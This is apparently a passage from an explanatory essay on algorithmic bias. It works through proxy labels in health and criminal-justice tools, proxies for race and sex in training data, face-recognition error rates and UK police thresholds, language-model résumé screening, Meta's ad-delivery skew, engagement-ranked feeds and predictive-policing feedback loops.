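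In 2025 researchers returned to the cost label to test whether a small sample could expose the problem. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* reports that a tool called AEquity could identify the least biased of the same three outcomes using data on 1,024 patients. This could let a hospital check its label with much less data, but only if it has already recorded a better outcome.

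Even a count of chronic conditions is a proxy for health, because it includes only diagnosed conditions. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*, a 2026 review, warns that recorded outcomes may reflect access to care rather than disease. If Black patients in the Obermeyer study had more undiagnosed illness than white patients, the real gap in health was wider than the measured one.

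A poor target is only one possible fault in a health algorithm. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* reports that SCORE2, a European tool, performs worse in the Netherlands for poorer people and those of non-Dutch origin, even though it predicts cardiovascular disease itself rather than its cost. By contrast, *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates*, a 2026 study of automated alerts, found that Black patients were no less likely than White patients to receive alerts, and that clinicians were no less likely to act on them. Equal rates are reassuring, but they would not be enough to show fairness if one group needed more alerts.

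### Arrest as a record of crime

The risk tool COMPAS counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Jacobs and Wallach point out that this measure includes false arrests and leaves out crimes that lead to no arrest.

Suppose courts release defendants in the north and south of a city, and 20% in each area commit another crime. Police patrol the north heavily and arrest half of those who reoffend there, but only a quarter of those who reoffend in the south. The recorded reoffending rates will be 10% and 5%, and a model fitted to them will rate northerners as twice as risky.

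The court would normally test the model on cases held back from training, but the same police produced those records. On those records, the model that predicts 10% and 5% has an average squared error of about 0.069, while a model that gave everyone the correct probability, 20%, would have an error of 0.085, so the wrong model would score better. Comparing the model with other risk tools wouldn't help if they also used arrests, and Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement between such tools could create a false sense of security.

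Giving a model more information can make it worse at predicting the outcome that matters. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, simulated a case in which arrests depended on both a person's behaviour and the policing of their neighbourhood. A model that included the neighbourhood predicted arrests better than a simpler model, but in some versions of the simulation it predicted crime worse. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) uses the same example and explains that this happens when neighbourhood and criminal behaviour are only weakly related. A developer who judged the two models by how well they predicted arrests would choose the one with more inputs, even when it predicted crime worse.

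Arrest records do not necessarily exaggerate offending by Black people, though there is ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences, where police go looking for crime. Many researchers therefore prefer to use arrests for violent crime, where officers have less discretion. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) tested this choice on about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each incident involved one victim and one offender, each of whom was either Black or White.

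Within states, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates for murder and rape. For robbery and assault, they generally arrested White offenders at higher rates, largely because arrest rates were lower in places where more of the offenders were Black. Fogliato and colleagues suggest two explanations. Police may put less effort into solving less serious violent crimes against Black victims, or residents who have long experienced harsh policing may be less willing to cooperate. When the researchers adjusted for the circumstances of each crime, the apparent effect of race changed direction depending on which crimes they included. No single correction for race would fix records like these, and the data omit unreported crimes.

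### Whether a better label solves the problem

Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that label biases can be fixed without new statistical methods. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) likewise blames the human decision to use rearrest as a proxy for reoffending. A defender of neutral optimisation could say that the computer did what people asked, so they only need to ask for the right thing.

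Changing the care-management algorithm's label removed most of the measured bias, so the bias was not inherent in optimisation. But somebody had to decide what the programme was for, and that could not be determined from the data. Total cost is a sensible target for saving money, avoidable cost for preventing emergencies, and chronic conditions for helping the sickest. The spending records were accurate about what happened, but they measured spending, and the programme was supposed to find people who needed care.

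An organisation can get a better label if it can observe what it wants in another way, even a slower or more expensive one. For example, the welfare office could check a random sample of applications instead of relying on mistakes that earlier investigators happened to find. Fraud would be harder to label, because it depends on intent. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, notes that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions used any inaccuracy in a claim as its proxy for fraud, so honest mistakes counted as fraud.

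No good label exists for crime in general. Arrests for violence are more meaningful than arrests for any offence, but there are fewer of them to learn from. Victim surveys give a racial breakdown of violent offenders that roughly matches the arrest figures, which is some evidence that the totals are sound, but they cannot establish whether a particular defendant reoffended. Statisticians can try to correct for the error, but the methods that *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) lists rely on simplifying assumptions, and nobody has measured how arrests relate to criminal behaviour.

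Fixing a label requires noticing that it is wrong, which Obermeyer and colleagues could do because they had blood tests and diagnoses as well as bills. Coston proposes a partial test for cases where nobody can observe the true outcome. It compares how well a model predicts acceptable outcomes, such as a student's later grades, with how well it predicts something it should not be predicting, such as race. In a university admissions example, the model passed the test for gender but not for race. A valid model can fail the test, so failing is inconclusive. Passing is also limited evidence, because the people running the test choose which outcomes count as acceptable. If they accepted health spending, a model like Optum's could well pass.

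## Training data, and why removing race or sex from the inputs is not enough

A model can predict the right quantity and still work badly for some groups, because it also depends on the past cases it learned from. The Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), issued with other American agencies, warned that unrepresentative data, historical bias and inputs that correlate with a protected group can lead to unlawful discrimination.

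The most popular remedy is to delete race or sex from the inputs. This can help when the data record past discrimination, but only if no other input reveals a person's race or sex. In other cases, it makes the errors worse.

### Few examples and different patterns

Sampling bias arises when the past cases do not represent the people a system will score. A group may supply too few cases for a reliable estimate. Suppose 10% of a group's benefit applications contain an overpayment. With 900 past cases, the welfare office's estimate will nearly always fall between 8% and 12%. With 25 cases, it could easily be 4% or 20%. Collecting more cases from the group solves this problem.

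More cases will not help if an input means different things in different groups, as changes of address may have done at the welfare office. Suppose the office has 1,000 past applications from people who recently changed address. Of these, 900 came from people born in the country, and 30% contained an overpayment. The other 100 came from people born abroad, and only 10% contained one. The model has no other inputs, so it must give all 1,000 people the same score. The score with the lowest average squared error is the overall rate:

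0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.28

This score is 0.02 too low for people born in the country and 0.18 too high for people born abroad. In general, if the minority's share of the cases is w and the two groups' rates differ by d, the score will be wrong by w × d for the majority and (1 − w) × d for the minority. If the minority is 10% of the cases, the error for the minority is nine times the error for the majority.

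The optimiser is working correctly here. A score of 0.20 would be equally far from both groups' true rates, but it would raise the average squared gap between the score and the true rates from 0.0036 to 0.01. Training on ten times as many applications in the same proportions would still produce a score of 0.28. The model can score both groups correctly only if it has an input that distinguishes them.

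### Copied decisions

Sometimes the recorded outcome is a human decision. Suppose an employer hired 40% of the men and 20% of the women from a pool of equally qualified applicants. A model that predicts hiring from sex will score men at 0.4 and women at 0.2. Those scores accurately describe what the employer did, so testing the model on records held back from training would reveal no problem.

Removing sex from the inputs works here if nothing else in the records reveals it. Everyone would then score 0.36, the overall hiring rate. Real applications usually contain other details that reveal the applicant's sex.

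Amazon had this problem with software that rated job applicants from one to five stars, according to a 2018 Reuters investigation by Jeffrey Dastin. Its engineers began building the software in 2014 and trained it on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. By 2015 they had realised that it was not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", though the size of the penalty is not public. The engineers made the software ignore those terms but could not be sure it would not treat other terms the same way, and Amazon eventually disbanded the team. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but Reuters' sources said recruiters had looked at its recommendations without relying on them alone.

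### Inputs that reveal a group together

The word "women's" is an obvious proxy, an input that carries information about a protected group without naming it. Other proxies are harder to spot because they reveal the group only in combination. Until 2010, for example, British women could draw the state pension from 60 and men from 65. A bank that deleted its customers' sex but kept their year of birth and the year their pension began could often still infer their sex.

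| Year of birth | Pension began | Difference | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1935 | 1995 | 60 | Woman |
| 1935 | 2000 | 65 | Man |
| 1940 | 2000 | 60 | Woman |
| 1940 | 2005 | 65 | Man |

A customer's birth year and the year their pension began together identify their sex if they claimed on time, because women's pensions began at 60 and men's at 65. Someone born in 1935 whose pension began on time in 2000, for example, is a man. Even a very simple formula can use this. If it adds 0.01 for each year of the starting date and subtracts 0.01 for each year of the birth date, it adds 0.60 to every woman's score and 0.65 to every man's. If men and women repaid at different rates in the past, fitting the model will tend to produce such weights, even if nobody intends it. An analyst who checked each date separately against sex would find very little, because both men and women were born in 1935 and both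 started pensions in 2000.

DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, had the same problem with a rule that people wrote by hand. Students who lived away from their parents could get a grant, and some gave a false address to get it. Between 2012 and 2023, DUO scored more than 350,000 students from 0 to 180 to help staff decide whom to investigate. The score depended on type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. Vocational students, younger students and those living near their parents scored higher.

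DUO had no individual records of students' migration background. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, therefore tested whether an audit could find the affected students without such records. Their method starts with all students in one cluster and repeatedly splits the cluster in which the "high risk" label varies most. It stops when further splits would make the clusters too small. The researchers formed the clusters on 80% of the data and tested the differences on the rest. Only afterwards did they estimate each cluster's migration background, using totals from the national statistics office. These are the results for 214,599 students in 2014:

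| Typical students in the cluster | Number | Labelled high risk | Estimated non-European migration background |
|---|---|---|---|
| University, often aged 19–20, far from parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Mostly higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| More often vocational, closer to parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The method formed the clusters from the same three inputs that determined the score, so large differences in the "high risk" column are expected. The last column is more important because it shows that a rule that didn't mention origin fell much more heavily on students with a non-European background. Inputs again revealed more in combination. Young students in general were less likely to have such a background, but 15- to 18-year-olds living within a kilometre of their parents were much more likely to.

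The audit compared selection rates. Holstege and colleagues could not establish whether DUO had wrongly suspected one group more often, because it had manually reviewed only 3,179 students. Under European law, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination even without such proof, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. In 2024 the Dutch education minister apologised and announced €61 million in compensation.

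### When deleting the label does harm

Removing a group label can also hurt the people the removal was meant to protect. The table compares how a model without place of birth and a model with it treat the 1,000 applicants who had changed address. It assumes the office investigates everyone who scores above 0.2.

| | Without place of birth | With place of birth |
|---|---|---|
| Score of applicants born in the country | 0.28 | 0.30 |
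| Score of applicants born abroad | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Born abroad, form correct, payment held up | 90 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| False alarms in total | 720 | 630 |
| Overpayments missed | 0 | 10 |

When the model doesn't have the label, the office holds up every correct application from people born abroad who have moved. Adding the label ends all of these delays. The model with the label misses ten overpayments, but even if each miss counts as four false alarms, its weighted error total is 670, compared with 720 for the model without it.

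In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Sam Corbett-Davies, Sharad Goel and colleagues report that women in Broward County, Florida, reoffended less often than men with the same COMPAS score. A judge who read the scores the same way for both sexes would therefore overestimate the women's risk. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed a version of COMPAS that took sex into account, reasoning that this made it more accurate.

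A group label can also raise suspicion of the group, as in the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal. From 2013 the tax authority used a model to choose benefit applications for manual checks. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model learned from past applications marked correct or incorrect, and not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's risk score. Officials who checked high-scoring applications received no explanation of the scores. The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud or made them repay benefits in full over small mistakes, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The model was only one cause, and harsh repayment rules caused much of the harm.

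The Dutch data protection regulator found that the authority had not needed nationality for this purpose and that using it was discriminatory. In December 2021 it fined the authority €2.75 million. Deleting nationality would have ended the open discrimination, but, as DUO's rule shows, the remaining inputs could still have picked out many of the same families. Even if errors had been more common among foreign nationals, a parent who had filled in the form correctly could fairly object to being treated with extra suspicion because of other people's mistakes.

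### Face recognition

Face recognition can show gaps between groups even when nobody has copied a biased decision. Its labels are usually sound because, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* points out, whether two photographs show the same person has an objectively correct answer. Developers train a network to give a pair of images a high similarity score if they show the same person and a low score if they don't. Users then choose the threshold for a match.

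In the best-known early audit, *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs on a related task, guessing a person's sex from a photograph. The highest error rate among the three was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. A year later the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 face-matching algorithms from 99 developers, according to Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics*. NIST found that false positive rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates often differed by less than a factor of three.

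The two kinds of error have partly different causes. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false negatives depend strongly on the quality of the photograph, which suffers when dark-skinned faces are poorly lit. False positive rates differ between groups even with good photographs, when an algorithm gives higher similarity scores to pairs of different people from one group. One possible reason is that the training images include too few faces from that group.

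Accuracy has since improved greatly, but the gaps remain. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, describes one algorithm whose false positive rate for East Asian women was about 200 times its rate for European women. Another algorithm's rate for West African women was 19 times its rate for European women. For a third, no group's rate was more than three times that of European women, so large gaps are not inevitable. The test database held over three times as many East Asian as Eastern European women, which created more chances for a false match but could explain only a small part of a 200-fold gap. It held fewer West African than Eastern European women, so group size cannot explain the higher rate for West African women.

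NIST also notes that a system normally uses one fixed threshold because it cannot adjust to the person in the photograph. This can produce very different error rates for different groups.

### The British police tests

British police use a face-matching algorithm made by Cognitec to search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. They run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The National Physical Laboratory tested the algorithm on 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets, and published the results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (December 2025). The laboratory mixed their pictures with some 180,000 custody photographs, with roughly equal numbers of men and women and of Asian, Black and White people. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not.

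With no threshold, the algorithm put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, but it would also return candidates for everyone who was not in the database. The table shows how the hit rate and the false positive rate changed as the laboratory raised the threshold. The hit rate is the share of searches for people in the database that found the right person. The false positive rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that returned someone else.

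| Threshold | Hits: Asian | Hits: Black | Hits: White | False positives: Asian | False positives: Black | False positives: White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% |
| 0.75 | 100.0% | 99.5% | 99.1% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 2.4% |
| 0.80 | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.7% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% |
| 0.85 | 99.2% | 96.8% | 96.9% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| 0.90 | 97.9% | 86.9% | 91.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

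At a threshold of 0.80, the groups had similar hit rates but very different false positive rates. The average for Black people also hid a difference between women, at 9.9%, and men, at 0.4%. At 0.90 there were no false positives in any group, but hit rates differed, and the algorithm missed about 13% of the Black people it should have found. The best compromise was around 0.85, where the differences in false positive rates were not statistically significant.

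A false positive here directly affects somebody with a custody photograph, who may become a suspect, rather than the person in the crime-scene picture. The National Physical Laboratory also found that the mix of people police search for can influence who appears in the results more than the algorithm's bias does. Its test photographs were mostly good, whereas police often have only a blurred security-camera frame.

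Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports, from internal documents, that the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Police forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

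The forces had a real concern, because a poor photograph lowers the similarity score of a correct match as well as a false one. But the fall from 56% to 14% doesn't show how many offenders the police lost, because the figures include both good and bad leads. The Home Office and the police would not disclose the current threshold, but the Home Office said that at the operational setting the algorithm found over 99% of people who were in the database. In the laboratory's results, the algorithm reached that rate only at a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the gap in false positives was large.

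The Home Office defended the system by pointing out that trained officers check every result. It also bought a new algorithm that it said could run with no significant difference between groups, and asked the police inspectorate to investigate. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, the inspectors reported in November 2026 that the algorithm was still more likely to flag people from ethnic minorities wrongly. Some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead that needed further enquiries. According to inspection figures cited in CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article from a company that sells face-matching software, police made 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match.

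By November 2025 British police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, though nobody knows how many people they questioned by mistake. The Federation of American Scientists counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in the United States by March 2026, mostly of Black people. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in custody after a search using a grainy picture of a partly hidden face. Police arrested him without corroborating evidence, so a better algorithm would have fixed only part of the problem.

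### Language models that read résumés

Employers can also ask the language model behind a chatbot to assess applicants. The model doesn't need to be trained on the employer's hiring records, but it has learned from vast amounts of human writing, in which names are associated with sex and race. Researchers test for bias by changing only the name on a résumé, and their results conflict.

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan, 2024) tested models that rank résumés by how closely their text matches a job description. The models favoured names associated with White people in 85% of the tests and women's names in 11%. *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (Jiafu An and colleagues, 2025) examined the scores that five chat models gave to about 361,000 randomised résumés. The models gave women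 higher scores than men with similar qualifications, but Black men lower scores than White men. These differences would change the chance of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points.

David Rozado's *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (2025) asked 22 models to choose between two candidates, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. The models picked the candidate with the woman's name about 57% of the time. They also picked the candidate listed first in the prompt more than 60% of the time, so a test that always listed the woman second could have found a preference for men.

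The size of the result also depends on how the question is asked. A model with a very slight preference may score two equal candidates less than a point apart, but could choose the same one almost every time if forced to pick. Wilson and Caliskan's 85% is the share of tests that found a preference and doesn't measure how strong it was. So An's design is more relevant to an employer who interviews everyone above a certain score, and the comparative tests are more relevant to one who ranks applicants against each other.

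In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) found that telling models not to discriminate removed the bias in simple tests. But when they added realistic details, including a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to be highly selective, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. Developers have since released several generations of newer models, which may behave differently.

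Removing names would not stop these systems from treating people differently by race. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models short texts in African American English and standard American English and asked what jobs the writers might have. The models matched writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, even though the texts didn't mention the writers' names or race.

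## Bias that arises while a system runs: advertising, ranking and feedback

Some biases appear only while a system is running, whereas a biased objective, label or dataset is in place before its first decision. An employer can open a job advert to everyone and still reach mostly men, because the platform decides separately for each user which advert to show.

### How an advertising auction works

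Each time someone opens Facebook, the platform holds an auction among the adverts whose chosen audience includes that person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that Facebook's owner, Meta, uses to value an advert:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The bid is what the advertiser is willing to pay for an action, such as a click. Advertisers usually set only a budget, and the platform bids for them. The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that this user will take the action, and the quality score rates the advert's text and pictures. The advert with the highest total value wins. In many auctions of this kind, the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up.

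Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women each open the app once. An employer bids £1 per click on a job advert, and the platform predicts that 2% of either sex would click. Leaving quality scores aside, the advert is worth 2p per showing. If the best rival advert is equally likely to be worth any amount from 0 to 4p, the job advert wins half the auctions.

If shops pay more to reach women, so that the best rival advert in a woman's auction is worth anything from 0 to 5p, the job advert wins only two-fifths of those auctions. The gap between men and women widens if the platform also predicts, from earlier job adverts, that 2.4% of men and 1.6% of women would click.

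| | Men reached | Women reached | Men's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same competition, same predictions | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Stronger competition for women | 500 | 400 | 56% |
| Stronger competition and lower predictions for women | 600 | 320 | 65% |

The employer could not detect the stronger competition from its bill. In the second row, the advert wins only when the best rival is worth less than 2p, so the employer pays an average of 1p per showing for both men and women. It pays nothing for the more expensive auctions because it loses them. With equal predictions, a bid of £2.50 per click would have won every auction and reached both sexes equally.

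### Experiments with job adverts

In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) found this kind of gap on Facebook. They ran an advert in 191 countries, open to all adults, for information about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Facebook showed it about 2.5 million times to men and 2.0 million times to women. Among people aged 35 to 44, Facebook showed it 45% more often to men than to women.

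Women who saw the advert clicked on it more often than men did (0.167% against 0.131%), so a lack of interest cannot explain why fewer women saw it. Women also used Facebook at least as actively as men, and the gap was no larger in countries where women had less education or worked less. Lambrecht and Tucker therefore looked at prices. Facebook advised advertisers to bid about 5 cents more per click for women than for men, and about 12 cents more for women aged 25 to 34. A possible reason comes from one online retailer's data, in which women who clicked on its adverts were more likely than men to put something in their basket.

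The careers site paid an average of 12 cents a click for both sexes, as one would expect if it had lost the expensive auctions, as in the worked example. Lambrecht and Tucker could not see the other advertisers' bids, so they call their explanation suggestive rather than conclusive. They add that publishing the algorithm would not have warned regulators, who would have found only a program that kept advertisers' costs down.

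Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, ran the same advert with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was over 55% male at the lowest budgets and under 45% male at the highest.

Ali and colleagues then kept the budget fixed and varied the advert. Pictures had by far the largest effect. To find out whether Facebook was responding to users' reactions or to the pictures themselves, they made some photographs 98% transparent. Users saw a white square, but software could still detect the image. In a test open to all American users, the audience was about 60% male for adverts with hidden pictures stereotypically of interest to men, and about 45% male for those with hidden pictures stereotypically of interest to women. Facebook was evidently classifying the images automatically and using the result to choose an audience.

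Finally, they advertised eleven kinds of job, targeting the same audience at the same time and with the same budget. In the most extreme cases, adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, adverts for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female, and adverts for taxi companies reached one that was 75% Black. All the adverts faced the same competition, so the price of reaching each group cannot explain the differences in who saw them.

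Facebook could still have replied that more men than women are qualified to fell trees. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) therefore compared pairs of jobs that need similar qualifications but have different workforces. For example, 98% of delivery drivers at Domino's, the pizza chain, were men, while more than half of those at Instacart, a grocery service, were women. The other pairs were software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix, and sales staff at a car dealer and a jeweller.

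The researchers ran each pair three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn. In all nine Facebook comparisons, the advert for the company or industry with more women reached a significantly more female audience. On LinkedIn, eight of the nine comparisons showed no significant difference. In these tests, the researchers asked the platforms to find people likely to apply or click. When they instead asked Facebook to reach as many people as possible, the gaps shrank but remained significant in seven of nine comparisons. An advertiser's choice of objective can therefore add to the skew, but it did not cause all of the skew here.

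### Meta's changes and the European rulings

Facebook agreed in 2019 to stop housing, job and credit advertisers from targeting people by age, sex or postcode. The change did not address skew in delivery, and it could block attempts to correct that skew. Before the agreement, Lambrecht and Tucker had tried to balance their audience by running separate campaigns for men and women, but Facebook rejected the adverts under a similar rule against single-sex job advertising.

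In June 2022 Meta settled a housing discrimination case with the American government. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, it paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and built a "Variance Reduction System" for housing adverts. The system compares each group's share of an advert's showings with its share of all advert showings among the people eligible to see that advert. If the eligible shares are 50% men and 50% women but the advert's showings are 40% and 60%, the variance is

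½ × (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.1

In other words, a tenth of the showings would have to move from women to men. The system periodically measures this gap and adjusts the advertiser's bids to reduce it. Meta agreed that, among adverts with at least 1,000 showings, it would keep the variance below 10% by sex for 91.7% of them and by estimated race for 81%. The settlement provided for court oversight until 27 June 2026.

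Imana and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that these targets leave gaps. The targets count showings rather than people, so showing an advert once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfect balance. They also give large and small adverts equal weight. Using data on political adverts, Imana and colleagues estimated that if Meta exempted the largest 19% of adverts, the correction for race would miss about 79% of showings.

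The same researchers tested the system by running adverts in pairs, one with it and one without. They switched it on by labelling adverts for products such as shampoo or golf as housing adverts. In all 18 comparisons by race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit adverts, but it had much less effect on them. One hair-product advert reached an audience that was 60–65% Black without any label, 55–60% with a job or credit label, and 43–44% with a housing label.

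In improving balance, the system also cut the number of people reached by an average of 9.8% across all 36 pairs and raised the cost of reaching each thousand by 12%. In four of six detailed tests, both groups saw less of the advert than before. Imana and colleagues got better results for users and advertisers by splitting the budget between groups, so these drawbacks were not inevitable.

The campaign group Global Witness tested job adverts in the Netherlands, France, Ireland, the United Kingdom, India and South Africa. It used real vacancies with gender-neutral words and pictures, according to Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the Dutch women's rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann, in an October 2026 interview for Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*. Facebook showed adverts for mechanics mostly to men and adverts for preschool teachers mostly to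 women.

On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta had discriminated by sex in showing job adverts to Dutch users. It said Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm, according to *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (Dotto, 2025). Meta had failed to show that the algorithm did not discriminate, according to a CNN report carried by KVIA, and this counted against it. On 10 October 2025 France's Defender of Rights also found indirect discrimination, and recommended that Meta make its job advertising non-discriminatory. Meta rejected the French ruling, according to *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (Reuters, 2025).

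### Ranking by predicted engagement

Social media feeds also rank posts by predicted response, but without an advertiser's bid. For each post a user could see, a model predicts how likely the user is to like it, reply to it or share it. The platform multiplies each likelihood by a weight for that action, adds the results and puts the posts with the highest totals first.

Suppose a platform ranks posts by predicted engagement, counting a like as 1 and a reply as 10. A council's notice about a closed road has a 5% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. An insult to a political party has a 3% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.03 + 0.20 = 0.23 and appears first. If a reply counted as only 1, the notice would score 0.055 and the insult 0.050, so the notice would appear first. The platform's choice of weights changes which post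 appears first, even though the predictions stay the same. An angry reply also counts as engagement, even if the user would rather not have seen the post.

Two experiments on X, formerly Twitter, tested whether ranking affects political attitudes. In 2023, Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to the ranked feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, their 2026 paper in *Nature*, reports that the ranked feed promoted conservative posts and demoted posts from traditional news organisations.

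Users who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved towards conservative positions on some subjects, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. One likely reason is that the ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they kept seeing after they switched. Neither switch had a significant effect on which party people supported or on how they felt about the other side.

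In a study published in *Science* in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues changed only the position of certain political posts in users' feeds on X. For ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 users ran a browser extension that used a language model to find posts expressing hostility to the other party or anti-democratic attitudes, and moved those posts up or down. Seeing fewer of them made users feel about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them feel about two points colder.

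The first experiment compares two complete feeds, so it measures the effect of X's real algorithm but does not show which part of the algorithm was responsible, or whether conservative posts rose because they attracted more engagement or because somebody at X had favoured them. The second experiment isolates the effect of one kind of post, but X did not choose the change it tests.

People may also be unable to avoid a ranked feed for long. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court found that Meta had broken the EU's Digital Services Act by failing to preserve users' choice of a chronological feed (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*). The court ordered Meta to let Dutch users keep that choice when they reopened the app.

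### Whether platforms only reflect their users

A platform could argue that it favours nobody because its auction only responds to differences in what men and women click on and how much advertisers value them. It could add that if women would rarely click on an advert for lumber jobs, showing it to them wastes the employer's money and the women's time.

The experiments rule out some versions of this defence. A lack of clicks from women does not explain the result for the careers advert, and differences in qualifications do not explain the gap between Domino's and Instacart. Ali and colleagues swapped the pictures on a bodybuilding advert and a cosmetics advert after about six hours. Within an hour the audiences had largely switched, although men's and women's click rates had not changed significantly. So Facebook was not simply learning from responses to those adverts.

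The platform could still have been using accurate patterns from earlier adverts. Perhaps women are less likely to click on a Domino's advert than on an Instacart one. Outside researchers cannot see the platform's predictions or know how people who never saw an advert would have responded. The LinkedIn results suggest that a platform can deliver job adverts without this skew, but LinkedIn has different users. The researchers inferred sex from location, which LinkedIn withheld for roughly a third or more of the people reached.

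Even accurate predictions would not make the result neutral in effect. A woman who wants to deliver pizzas may miss the advert because other women ignored similar ones. She may also miss it because a shop outbid the employer, though neither company has any view about who should deliver pizzas. The defence is strongest as a claim about intent, since these experiments do not show that anybody at Facebook wanted to keep women out of particular jobs. But Facebook chose to combine bids and predictions in this way, and the housing system shows that the company could change the result.

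### Feedback loops

The claim that a system reflects behaviour is even weaker in a feedback loop, where the system influences which behaviour gets recorded. In predictive policing, the standard example, software directs patrols to places with many recorded crimes, officers find crimes there, and the new records go back into the software.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, model this with an urn of coloured balls. A police force has one officer and two districts, A and B. Each red ball stands for a recorded crime in A, and each black ball for one in B. Every day follows the same steps:

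1. The officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching district.
2. If the officer finds a crime, the force adds another ball of that colour.
3. If the officer finds nothing, the urn stays the same.

Suppose the districts have equal crime and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. The first recorded crime makes the officer twice as likely to return to that district as to visit the other. The chance that the first ten recorded crimes are all in the same district is 18%. If the officer had chosen by tossing a coin each day, it would be 0.2%.

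An urn that starts with more balls tends to preserve its initial imbalance. In the long run, A's share of the balls settles at a value drawn from a beta distribution, whose shape depends only on the starting numbers. If the force starts with 60 records from A and 40 from B, A's share will end up at 60% on average, and nearly always between 50% and 70%. Years of patrolling will not reliably correct the original difference, even though every record is accurate and crime is equal in A and B.

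The result is more extreme when crime differs even slightly between A and B. If a patrol finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, patrols allocated in proportion to crime would spend about 48% of their time in A. In the model, A's share instead falls towards zero, because B gains records slightly faster, which brings it more patrols and therefore more records.

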